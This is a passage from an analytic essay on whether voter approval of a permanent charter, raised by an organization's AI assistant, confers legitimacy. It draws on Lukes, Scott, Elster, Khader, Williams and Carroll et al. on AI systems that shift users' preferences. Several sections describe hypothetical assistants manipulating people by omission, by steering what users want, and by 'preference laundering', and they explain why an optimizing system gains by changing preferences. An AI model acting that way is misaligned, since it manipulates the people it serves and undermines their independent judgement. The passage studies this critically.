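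If no more votes will follow, the elite does nothing when the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise it moves support to exactly one half, as long as this costs less than *H*, because a larger majority would cost more and gain nothing. It never moves opinion further than the distance Δ at which *c*(Δ) = *H*.

If another vote is coming, the elite must consider that it may want the opposite policy next time. Suppose 60% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, the elite has an even chance of changing its preference before the next vote, both votes matter equally to it, and the cost of moving public opinion rises with the square of the distance moved. The elite then does best by paying to shrink its majority to about 57%. Giving up three points costs little now, and if its preference changes, it will have to move opinion only seven points instead of ten.

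Kunievsky proves that an elite facing an endless series of such votes never moves opinion away from an even split, and keeps it there once it arrives. When persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite still prefers an even split but can move opinion towards it in larger steps.

Competition complicates the result. Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is then dangerous for today's ruler, because the rival can win it over for almost nothing. The ruler may prefer a majority so large that the rival would have to move opinion by at least Δ to overturn it. With costs that rise with the square of the distance, the size of that majority depends on the price of persuasion:

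| Cost of moving opinion 10 points, as a share of *H* | Furthest an elite will move opinion (Δ) | Smallest majority safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 points | 70% |
| 6.25% | 40 points | 90% |
| Under 4% | More than 50 points | None |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a ruler therefore needs a larger majority to be safe, until no majority is large enough. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry between two elites, low persuasion costs lead to an evenly split public, because neither elite can stop the other from winning people back.

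He supports these results with proofs and simulations but does not test them on data about how rulers behave. He assumes that only the elite in power can move opinion, that the public never resists, and that opinion stays where the elite leaves it until someone moves it again. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which found that more than half of the persuasive effect had gone after about a month. If opinion drifts back on its own, dividing the public in advance does little for the elite. In the model, "polarization" means only that opinion is evenly divided, so the results do not imply that people will come to hate each other.

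A permanent charter resembles the case where no more votes follow. Starting from 46%, the organization would gain about four points, perhaps add a little for safety, and stop. The 52% result is close to what the model predicts, but an honest contest between evenly matched sides could easily end the same way, so a narrow margin is not evidence that anyone manufactured it.

### Manipulating a group

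Kunievsky's elite cares how large its majority is, but not who belongs to it. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro argue that this indifference allows a kind of manipulation that we cannot detect by examining individual voters.

Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. A pensioner named Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property, inspiring a protest movement called "Do So!". The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica amplified the movement with graffiti that seemed to be by young people, and used it to encourage young people not to vote. The firm expected young Indo-Caribbeans to vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, which would help its client, the party most Indo-Caribbeans supported. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, later boasted in a sales presentation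 that this had swung the election by about 6%. In public, he said the campaign was a protest against corruption and denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes.

Pham and colleagues think that someone manipulated young voters as a group, even though perhaps none of them was manipulated very much, since many already distrusted politicians. Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether people get real reasons, and Pham and colleagues extend this definition from individuals to groups. They call the manipulation "emergent" when its effect appears only in the group and does not depend on which members respond. A manipulator can achieve this by contacting many people in the expectation of changing a few, or by using trusted local sources that hide where the message came from.

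The definition requires a manipulator, although the name might suggest that nobody is responsible. It would not cover thousands of candidates and companies each improving what chatbots say about them, even if voters ended up with a badly distorted picture that nobody had planned. The filters of the propaganda model are closer to this unplanned distortion. The difference matters for consent because a ruler who arranged the distortion produced the voters' judgement, while one who only happens to benefit from it did not.

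Pham and colleagues argue that emergent manipulation damages legitimacy by destroying the trust people need to act together. They imagine an assembly in which everyone wants to build a school, but rumours of free-riding persuade each member that the others won't contribute. Each then has good reason to vote against it, and the assembly rejects a school they all want. The example is convincing because the members share an aim. It is less clear that young Trinidadians shared one, since some may have wanted to protest by staying at home.

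There is also little evidence that such campaigns work. Pham and colleagues concede that the effects of Cambridge Analytica's methods are unclear, and Klincewicz and colleagues think the panic over its work in the 2016 American election was unjustified. Their argument may fit the charter vote better. The organization's assistant talks with people throughout the country, and only a few in every hundred, no matter which, need to change sides. Critics of the result would have to show that the organization did not care whether its arguments gave people good reason to approve the charter, but they would not have to identify the voters who changed sides or show that anyone's judgement had failed. The best evidence of that indifference would probably be the organization's instructions to the assistant.

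## Power over what people want

Propagandists usually try to change people's answers to questions already being asked. A ruler with enough influence might be able to keep a question from being asked at all, because people who never think of an arrangement as a problem don't demand a vote on it. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) calls this the third dimension of power, which prevents conflict by shaping what people want and believe. He proposed the idea in the book's first edition in 1974 to explain how people could willingly support an order that harms them. This kind of power is hard to prove because its main sign is a lack of complaints.

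### A steel town that did not complain

In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording who proposed each policy, who blocked it and who got their way. Different people won on urban renewal, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes calls this a one-dimensional view of power because it considers only who wins when people openly disagree.

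Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) shows what that view can miss. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies and no strong party organization, acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary did nothing until 1962. Gary had a strong party organization and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city.

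US Steel hardly took part in Gary's decision on a pollution law. The city finally passed one largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in, and Crenson found that the company influenced the law's content without taking any action on it. Dahl would have counted a victory for US Steel if it had fought a law in the city council and won, but under his method this influence would not have counted as an exercise of power.

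Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued that power has a second dimension, keeping issues off the agenda. Gary fits this description well. Activists there wanted an air pollution law for years but could not get US Steel to take a position. One of them recalled that executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", then do nothing. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. Crenson argues that people expected the company to object, so its reputation was enough to keep the issue off the agenda.

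Bachrach and Baratz held that if investigators found no complaint, even a private one, they should presume that people agreed with the way things were. Lukes objects that this rules out, by definition, the possibility that power produced the agreement. In Gary, power over what people want would mean that some residents were never bothered by the smoke, or thought it was normal for a steel town. Crenson thought local institutions could control "what people choose to care about".

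His evidence for this is weaker. He used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Leaders can report whether an issue came up, but they are not a reliable source on what residents wanted. Lukes himself places the study on the border between agenda control and power over wants.

Gary's residents may also have disliked the smoke but cared more about their wages. Lukes twice assumes that cleaner air would not have eliminated jobs. If residents believed it would, their silence looks more like a bargain than domination. Or they may have stopped wanting clean air because they could not get it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

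### Hegemony and false consciousness

The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison under Mussolini, asked why workers in Western Europe had not overthrown capitalism. He argued that the dominant class maintained "hegemony", rule by consent that it builds through schools, churches and the press until people accept its view of the world as common sense. Marxists say this produces "false consciousness", in which people misunderstand their own interests in a way that keeps them subordinate.

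Teachers and priests who pass on a hegemonic view generally believe it themselves, and little of what they say need be false. A liar, by contrast, knows some fact and hides it, and a leaked document can expose him. In the interview *When and how is power visible in politics?* (Randeria and Lukes, 2021), Lukes says that people often exercise this kind of power routinely, without intending to, and that those it misleads help to mislead themselves.

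An AI assistant could have this effect without saying anything false. For example, whenever people asked about hospitals, it might explain what the organization behind the charter planned to do about them and never mention that anyone else might run them. After some years, people might see the organization's rule as natural, the way people in Gary saw the smoke over their city.

Scholars disagree about what Gramsci meant by consent. Joseph Femia reads it as a state of mind, ranging from wholehearted belief to an uneasy feeling that the system is unjust but nothing else would work. Adam Przeworski denies that delusions can last on a mass scale. In his view, workers consent to capitalism by acting as if they can improve their lives within it, and they withdraw their consent if it stops delivering. On Przeworski's reading, farmers who approve the charter for the sake of crop insurance may know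 what they are doing. But they could not withdraw their consent if the insurance got worse, because the charter is permanent.

### What silence proves

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, thought nobody could study things that fail to happen. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, and an outsider who picks one and calls it suppressed is probably relying on his own politics. Polsby also warned that analysts who assign people "real" interests can dismiss anyone who disagrees as a victim of false consciousness. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not act as a theory of their interests predicts, we cannot tell whether power stopped them or the theory is wrong.

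Lukes replies that power may be present even where it is hard to prove. But he accepts that anyone who alleges it must justify the claims that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently and that some identifiable mechanism prevented them. In Crenson's study, East Chicago is the evidence for what Gary might have done, and the mechanism is US Steel's reputation and evasiveness.

Where there is no such neighbour, Lukes suggests watching what people do when power weakens or they get a chance to escape it. Gramsci observed that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. Lukes also cites how Czechs reacted when the communist government relaxed its controls in 1968.

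Lukes also discusses the Indian caste system, which outsiders have often believed rests on genuine consensus. Low castes adopted Brahmin customs in order to rise, although this was forbidden in theory, and the people then called Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality. The conversions are better evidence against consensus, since people who climb a hierarchy may well accept it. But missionaries persuade people as well as offering them an escape, so we can't assume that converts had wanted equality all along. Lukes concedes that this kind of evidence is never conclusive.

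He says that people themselves decide what their real interests are, by choosing independently of whoever has power over them, "e.g. through democratic participation". This partly protects his view from Isaiah Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves. But it doesn't help much in judging the charter, because the democratic participation in this case is the vote itself, and the vote's independence is in doubt.

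Lukes revised parts of his theory in 2005. He had originally defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests. He later thought this was wrong because power is an ability that its holder may never use, and powerful people can also serve the interests of others, so domination is only one kind of power. He had also treated each person as having a single set of interests, when a person's interests can conflict. A pensioner may want the best possible home care and a say in who governs, and the charter might advance one of these interests while damaging the other.

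Borrowing a phrase from Spinoza, he now describes domination as making people less free to live as their own nature and judgement dictate. He offers several defensible accounts of what this involves, and thinks they disagree partly over moral and political questions, so no neutral observer could settle every case.

He kept the terms "real interests" and "false consciousness", though he told Randeria that they had given him more trouble than anything else because they sound patronizing. He usually answers critics by asking whether they really believe people are never misled. Few would say yes, but that doesn't show who has been misled.

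### Pretending to agree

The political scientist James Scott offers a different explanation for silence in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). Drawing mainly on slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons, he argues that subordinates defer in public because defiance is dangerous, but say what they think where their masters can't hear them, such as in slave quarters and taverns. He calls this private talk the "hidden transcript".

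Scott distinguishes two theories of false consciousness: a thick one, in which subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, and a thin one, in which they only think their position is inevitable. He rejects both for the societies he studied. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

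Lukes saw something similar in communist Eastern Europe. He told Randeria that on his visits in the 1970s and 1980s he found no believers, although everybody knew how to behave. But he thinks Scott generalizes too far. Scott's examples come from places with open coercion, where people have most reason to pretend, and he tends to read deference as a tactic even when there is no private talk to check it against. Scott also concedes, as Lukes points out, that John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of miners in an Appalachian valley, supports both the thick and the thin theory.

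Scott's explanation does not fit the charter vote very well. His peasant bows because the lord is watching, but nobody needs to pretend in a secret ballot. If voters trusted the secrecy, the 52% probably meant their votes. If they suspected that an assistant knew them well enough to work out how they voted, some of them may have only pretended to agree.

Scott allows an exception for places where people have nowhere to talk freely, such as thought-reform camps. AI assistants might bring a much less coercive society closer to that condition. American campaigns can already read their chatbots' conversations with voters, and people who once complained in taverns may now complain to an assistant whose owner can read their complaints.

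### Domination of the will

*Captive Minds* (Margalit and Sharon, 2026) argues that manipulation is above all a way of exercising power, and that liberal philosophers have neglected it by concentrating on coercion. Avishai Margalit told the newspaper *Haaretz* that the crucial historical shift was from physical to psychological coercion, "from Stalin to Putin" (quoted in Grunberg, *Advantages*).

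Michael Ignatieff's review *Mass manipulation* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026) describes the argument in more detail. By his account, the book defines manipulation as "noncoercive compulsion" aimed at "domination of the will", and freedom as independence from such domination. One of its main examples is Iago, who uses Othello's love and trust to make him utterly dependent.

On this view, a ruler who made people want something good for them could still be dominating their will, so there is no need to say what people's real interests are. Lukes was attracted to the related view that people have a real interest in their own autonomy, but he did not adopt it, and he noted that most influence would then count as power.

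Margalit and Sharon need a way to avoid that result, and the review reports that they find the line hard to draw. They hold that at some point we can all recognize that we are under another's control, and must then submit or resist. This seems too optimistic, since Othello recognizes that he has been controlled only after he has killed his wife, and Lukes thinks power is most effective when it is hardest to observe.

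According to the Dublin Review of Books, they are "decidedly pessimistic" about whether democratic consent can keep its legitimacy. They think manipulation spreads like contamination, and they do not expect open debate to drive it out. They also have little faith in deliberative democracy, the view that free discussion among equals should authorize power, because citizens manipulate each other too, and polarized societies may lack the shared meanings that discussion requires. Goodall (2026), in *Not many people know this…*, finds them too harsh on social media, which she thinks often serves as a check on newspapers and television networks owned by billionaires. She also notes that they call their own conclusion "unsatisfying".

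They admit that what passes for consent is mostly acquiescence, and they hope at best that it will be active rather than passive. Ignatieff explains active acquiescence as consensual, in contrast to passive subjection, but this leaves unclear what citizens must do to qualify. Voters who discuss the charter with the assistant for months and then vote to approve it have been active by any ordinary standard. If they must also have formed their own will, active acquiescence is no easier to establish than consent.

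### Looking for it in the charter vote

Because Lukes demands a mechanism, investigators might start with the assistant's instructions. They would want a dated record of every change, to compare with changes in the assistant's answers and then in people's opinions. They should also look for omissions, since US Steel got its way largely by doing nothing. To narrow down the omissions, which Polsby complained are infinite, they can put the same questions to rival assistants and note what the others regularly mention and this one does not, such as the possibility of a charter that expires after five years.

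The organization might reply that it never intended to influence anyone. Lukes argues that a drug company exercises power over the public by selling a dangerous drug, even if its managers don't know of the danger, as long as they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anybody suspected that smoking was harmful. An organization with records of millions of conversations about its own charter could find out how those conversations affect people's opinions.

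Comparing users of the assistant with non-users would do the job that East Chicago did for Crenson. Suppose that 80% of voters use it, and that support changed as follows:

| Voters | Support before | Support after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (80%) | 47% | 54% | +7 |
| Non-users (20%) | 42% | 44% | +2 |
| Everyone | 46% | 52% | +6 |

Users end up ten points more favourable to the charter than non-users, but they were already five points more favourable at the start. If users would otherwise have moved two points, as non-users did, the assistant raised support by five points among users, or four points across the country. Without it, support would have reached 48% and the charter would have failed.

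The estimate could be too high, because users may be younger and might have warmed to the charter anyway. It could also be too low, because non-users talk to users, so the assistant may have caused some of the two-point shift among non-users. A better test would have the assistant start discussing the charter at a randomly chosen time in each district. Even a perfect test would measure only how much the assistant changed opinion. Investigators would still have to read the conversations to judge whether it persuaded people with good arguments or dominated them.

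They could also stop the assistant from discussing the charter with a random group of voters for a few months before the vote, and see whether that group's support falls back. This resembles Gramsci's example of the Church, but the result would be hard to interpret. Most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded on its own. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so support could fall back even if nobody had imposed it. The opinions that years of influence have shaped most deeply may also be the ones that last.

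All of these tests measure change from the original 46%. But if most people had already used the assistant for years when the organization proposed the charter, its everyday answers may have produced some of that 46% too. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, where US Steel was not in charge. If everyone in the country and its neighbours has grown up with the same assistant, investigators will have no unexposed group to use for comparison.

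## Preferences that adapt to what is available

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the fox's preferences can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would ignore how they were formed and conclude that the fox loses nothing. If people approve of a ruler because they see no prospect of another, their approval may be just as poor a justification for the ruler's power.

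### What counts as adaptation

Elster thinks the fox changes his mind unconsciously, because wanting what he cannot have is painful and deciding the grapes are sour relieves the pain. Stoics and Buddhists, by contrast, deliberately try to want only what is available, and they need not believe anything false about what they cannot have. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it.

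Learning also changes what people want, and an observer can mistake it for adaptation. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may have discovered its advantages or merely got used to it. Elster suggests that if she moves back and soon prefers the village again, she was probably adapting each time, but if she keeps missing the city, she learned something.

Indoctrination differs from the fox's case because someone else deliberately shapes the person's wants. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects resigned, even though rulers benefit from it. An AI assistant that talks with people every day might make this easier, but the persuasion experiments measured people's opinions about policies, not what they want from life.

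On the day of the charter vote, people can still accept or reject the charter, so sour grapes can explain a vote in favour only if the voter believes that the organization will end up in charge either way. Once the charter passes, nobody can remove the organization, and people have much more reason to adapt their preferences. If approval rose from 52% to 70% over the next ten years, it might be because the organization governs well, or just because people had stopped wanting what they could no longer have.

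### Satisfied people in bad conditions

*Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), by the economist Amartya Sen, describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in an Andhra Pradesh village without reliable clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their situation, the women apparently felt no anger about it and did not think of themselves as malnourished.

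Unlike the fox, who had wanted the grapes, some of these women may never have thought they could expect good health. Ingrid Robeyns notes in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that sour grapes are only one form of adaptation. The widows may also have felt worse than they admitted to an interviewer, in which case their preferences had not adapted and the survey measured their reluctance to complain.

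### Tests for a suspect preference

Elster's test depends on how a preference arose, which is a problem when the adaptation is harmless. Suppose a violinist injures her hand, takes up teaching, and gradually comes to prefer it to performing without ever deciding to. Her preference arose in much the same way as the fox's, but few people would tell her to disregard it.

Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test should be whether the person would endorse them on reflection. The violinist's love of teaching passes if she would endorse it. This seems right for her, but the test works badly for someone whom others have thoroughly indoctrinated, because that person reflects using the values they instilled. A devoted member of a sect might endorse his preferences more readily than a violinist with a few regrets would endorse hers.

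Nussbaum asks whether what a person prefers conflicts with a decent human life. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum relies on the concept of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it. Serene Khader offers a clearer one in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. On her definition, a person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and we believe they might change it if they examined it and their conditions improved. Khader does not say that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she wants to avoid treating people as mere victims of their circumstances.

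Malnutrition is an easy case for this test, but a contented household slave with a kind master is a harder one. He may be healthy, safe and well educated, so the verdict depends on whether flourishing includes having a say in who rules you. Nussbaum counts political participation as part of a decent life. Khader prefers a vague idea of flourishing that outsiders and the people concerned fill in together. This is a sensible way to design an aid programme. But if voters had to decide whether a good life requires political power before anyone could assess their approval of the charter, they would be debating much the same question as the one on the ballot.

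### Does the label insult people?

Telling voters their preferences are adaptive can sound like telling them they don't know their own minds. Khader replies that people with adaptive preferences are agents making reasonable choices among poor options. They may neglect their own good in one part of life and defend it stubbornly in another.

Khader also warns that outsiders may treat a choice as what a person wants overall, when that person is making the best of a bad situation. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, or overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. She does not prefer unprotected sex, and she has not forgotten her own interests. Similarly, if a pensioner votes for the charter because nobody else offers home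 care, his vote does not show that he wants to be ruled permanently.

Khader denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. In her review, Ann Cudd objects that Khader infers this partly from the harm the opposite view would do in practice, but a harmful view can still be true. Cudd also asks why we should call a woman's preference adaptive if she chooses rationally among bad options, instead of saying that she chose under bad conditions.

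Rosa Terlazzo's own account avoids some of this trouble. She asks whether a person had acceptable options, not whether what the person wants is acceptable. So someone may lack autonomy because of her circumstances even though other people could autonomously want the same thing. In the charter case, a critic using this account would object to a ballot that offered permanent authority as the only alternative to the status quo, not to the voters who chose that authority.

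### Three people who approve

Suppose the charter has passed, and three people say they approve of the new order. Ruth used to campaign in local elections, lost every time, and now says politics never interested her. Sam has used the organization's assistant since childhood. It always encouraged him to want things it could provide, and changed the subject when he wanted anything else. Maria spent ten years under an elected government and ten under the organization, and she prefers the organization.

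Ruth is the closest to the fox. Elster's test would count against her approval if her indifference grew out of her defeats without her noticing. But if she had considered her chances and deliberately chosen to spend her evenings gardening, that would be character planning. Reflection might reveal the difference. A conversation about her old campaigns could bring back her wish to have a say, or it could leave her happy with her garden.

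Sam's case is closer to indoctrination than to the story of the grapes, because he may never have had a wish to give up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for long interaction that turns a system's objectives into its user's wishes. The reflection test is weakest here, because Sam would probably endorse his wants and might well consult the assistant before answering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people who become dependent on a flattering AI often cannot recognize their dependency.

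Maria's approval looks the soundest because she has tried both systems. Her preference would probably not be adaptive under Khader's definition, even if living without a vote conflicts with flourishing, because she formed it while she knew a good alternative. Sam's preference might not be adaptive either if he is healthy, safe and comfortable. This suggests that a test based on basic flourishing is a poor guide to political approval.

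Like Sam, Maria judges the organization after living under it for ten years, and those years may have changed what she wants from a government.

### When a system changes the preferences that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system acts in a series of steps, and its actions can change a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action's score depends on that state of mind, so the same action can get a different score after the change. The mathematics does not determine which state of mind should be used to score actions.

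In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to being shown them. If Bob starts out ordinary, two steps of the same action give these totals:

| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
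|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob, at every step | 20 | −200 |
| Current Bob, as he is when each step begins | 20 | 0 |
| Final Bob, at every step | 20 | 200 |

The system scores ten times higher by changing Bob if the score is based on his final preferences. If it is based on his current preferences at each step, the system does better to leave him alone, because the 100 points that the new Bob awards only cancel out the 100 that the old Bob deducted. Adding a third step reverses this second result, since leaving him alone then scores 30 and influencing him scores 100.

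Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for simple models with two states of mind and an irreversible change. If the person's average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system judged by the person's preferences at each moment does best by making the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. An organization with permanent authority would have plenty of time to benefit from the influence.

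Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as an ordinary person, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

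Judging a system by people's final preferences allows for learning from experience, but it also lets the system shape those preferences in its own favor. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information. They also consider a cautious rule that permits the system to act only if the person would find the result at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. This generalizes Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people who are nudged towards a choice should agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial.

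For Bob, the cautious rule permits only leaving him alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge, though many people would think it did her good. No formula that uses only the scores can favour both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana. We also need to know something else, such as how each change came about or whether it was good for the person, which the tests for adaptive preferences are meant to establish.

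The charter loses if it is judged by the voters' initial preferences and wins if it is judged by their final ones. Pettigrew's proposal raises a different question, because someone who opposed the charter might still have welcomed the chance to hear the arguments for it. Officials could ask opponents about this before the assistant talks to them and again afterwards.

### Research since 2025

Preferences also change when no AI is trying to influence them. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to change at random.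 Keswani and colleagues conclude that whether AI should follow the earlier or the later answer depends on why the answer changed.

Random changes of this size could not explain the charter's victory. If 20% of voters on each side changed their minds at random, support would rise only from 46% to 47.6%, because most of the changes would cancel out. But the random changes would make it much harder to tell which voters the assistant had persuaded.

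*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. It describes how a system's recommendations can enter its later training data and make users more alike. A ruler could mistake this similarity for growing agreement. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines deliberately influencing the people whose choices train an AI system, so that the preferences they express fit the model that interprets them. The purpose is better measurement, but it is slightly uncomfortable that developers can improve the fit by influencing people.

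Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to govern how AI changes preferences instead of treating preferences as fixed. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and limited enough to prevent manipulation. They allow some influence, since schools and public health campaigns also shape what people want, often with good reason. But Sam could endorse his wants on reflection even if they resulted from more influence than the limit allowed, so someone would have to decide which requirement comes first and how much influence is too much. If the organization made those decisions about its own assistant, it would control both the influence and the standard for judging it.

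## Why approval produced by the ruler may not count

A ruler who uses power to win people's approval, and then cites that approval to justify the power, seems to be arguing in a circle. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams holds that such approval does not count. His principle is attractive but hard to apply, because every government influences what its citizens think of it, and it can do so by telling them the truth.

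### Williams's principle

Williams thinks politics must first secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A state that does this by terrorizing people becomes part of the problem politics is meant to solve. So a state that claims authority over people must offer each of them a justification of its power, and its success in dominating them is not a justification. Williams calls this requirement the basic legitimation demand. The Spartans did not try to meet it for the helots, a people they had enslaved. They openly treated the helots as enemies, and in at least one period new officials formally declared war on them, so a helot revolt was one side in a war fighting back.

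The state must offer everyone a justification, but not everyone has to accept it. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, quotes Williams as saying that it should satisfy a substantial number of the people, and perhaps also influential critics and the young. A charter that 52% of voters approve might therefore meet the demand, if their approval counts.

Williams adds that coercive power can drill people into accepting it. His critical theory principle is therefore that accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" being justified. He calls the principle sound but admits that it is difficult to decide what "produced by" means.

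In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed testing people's belief that their society is just by asking whether they would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines disadvantaged people who notice that they believe it only because members of the more powerful group taught them to. They then see that the teachers owe their authority to the same social system, so they have reason to trust the teachers only if the system is just. Finally they realize that the teachers would have taught this, and sincerely believed it, even if it were false, so the teaching gives them no reason to go on believing it.

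The charter vote differs from this example in two ways. First, voters trust the organization's assistant because it has helped them with other things, such as medical appointments, so its authority does not come from the charter. But its record on appointments shows little about how reliable it is on a question in which its owner has so much at stake. Second, the organization has no coercive power over the country until the charter passes. The 2005 wording of the principle would therefore apply more directly to a later vote, in which the organization already ruled and asked people to confirm its authority. The 2002 version is broader because it concerns any power that an advantaged group has over a disadvantaged one.

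### The argument from circularity

Applied to the charter, the argument runs as follows:

1. Having power does not in itself give anyone the right to rule.
2. An organization that claims this right must therefore offer something besides its power, and it offers the voters' approval.
3. If the organization's power produced the approval, the approval adds nothing to that power.
4. The organization's power did produce the approval.
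5. So the approval does not give the organization the right to rule.

Williams treats the first premise as an axiom. The fourth premise is only partly true, because 46% of voters favoured the charter before the assistant discussed it with anyone. But the argument still holds if it applies only to the 6% of voters who changed sides, because the charter loses without them.

The third premise needs a defence, because some things a ruler uses power to produce do count in the ruler's favour. A king who builds a hospital, for example, can fairly cite it in support of his rule. For the premise to hold, approval must lose something when the ruler produces it that a hospital does not. What it loses depends on what approval was supposed to contribute to legitimacy.

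Approval may matter because it is how people exercise their own authority. On this view, only they can transfer the authority they have over themselves, so a vote that the organization produced is the organization's act, just as a signature is the buyer's act if the buyer guides the seller's hand. Governing well afterward would not give the organization the authority that the people never transferred.

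This reading is persuasive when someone has bypassed the voters' judgement. It is less persuasive when a voter has argued with the assistant for months, weighed what it told her and changed her mind, because she contributed a good deal to her vote, unlike a person whose hand is guided to sign a document.

### Approval as evidence

Approval may matter instead because it is evidence that a ruler's power is acceptable. The people who will live under a charter know a lot about what they need, so their agreement is good evidence. It is weaker evidence if the ruler could get them to agree to any charter.

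Rossi (2024) argues in *Critical Responsiveness* that the beliefs supporting a hierarchy should not be a product of that hierarchy, because the powerful would then be judging their own case. An example is the belief that "father knows best" when people learned it in a family that the father dominates. Rossi objects because we can't rely on people to judge their own case correctly, not because it is unfair.

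Persuasion can make approval much weaker evidence that a charter is acceptable. Suppose we start out thinking that the charter is as likely to be acceptable as unacceptable. Without persuasion, voters would approve 80 out of 100 acceptable charters and 20 out of 100 unacceptable ones, so a yes vote raises our confidence that the charter is acceptable from 50% to 80%. With a very persuasive assistant, they approve 95 of the acceptable charters and 90 of the unacceptable ones. Only 95 of the 185 approved charters are then acceptable, so a yes vote raises our confidence to just 51%.

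| Influence on voters | Yes votes if acceptable | Yes votes if unacceptable | Confidence after a yes | Confidence after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Persuades for any charter | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Persuades only for acceptable charters | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the second row, 26 yes votes would support the charter only as strongly as one does in the first row. Even this assumes the votes are independent, which they would not be if the same assistant influenced them all.

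The last row shows that persuasion can also make a vote better evidence. If the assistant succeeds only when it has a good case, it helps voters recognize a good charter without making them any more likely to approve a bad one. The value of the vote as evidence therefore depends on whether the assistant would also have succeeded with an unacceptable charter. These figures are invented, but the experiments on false claims and conspiracy theories give some reason to worry that a real assistant could.

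If approval matters as evidence that an organization's rule is acceptable, other evidence, such as twenty years of governing a city well, can make up for what approval loses when the organization produces it. If approval matters because only the people can transfer authority, that record can't replace their agreement. Approval that is poor evidence of acceptability also isn't evidence that the rule is unacceptable. It leaves us about as unsure as we were before, and a 51% chance that the rule is acceptable is hardly enough for a decision that nobody can reverse.

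### Schools, elites and the origins of belief

States have always taught their citizens to accept them. Newey points out that schools instil habits of obedience well outside citizenship classes, and that the state decides what schools teach. If acceptance never counts when state power helped to produce it, hardly any government has acceptance that counts. We also don't reject Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, just because schools made us learn it.

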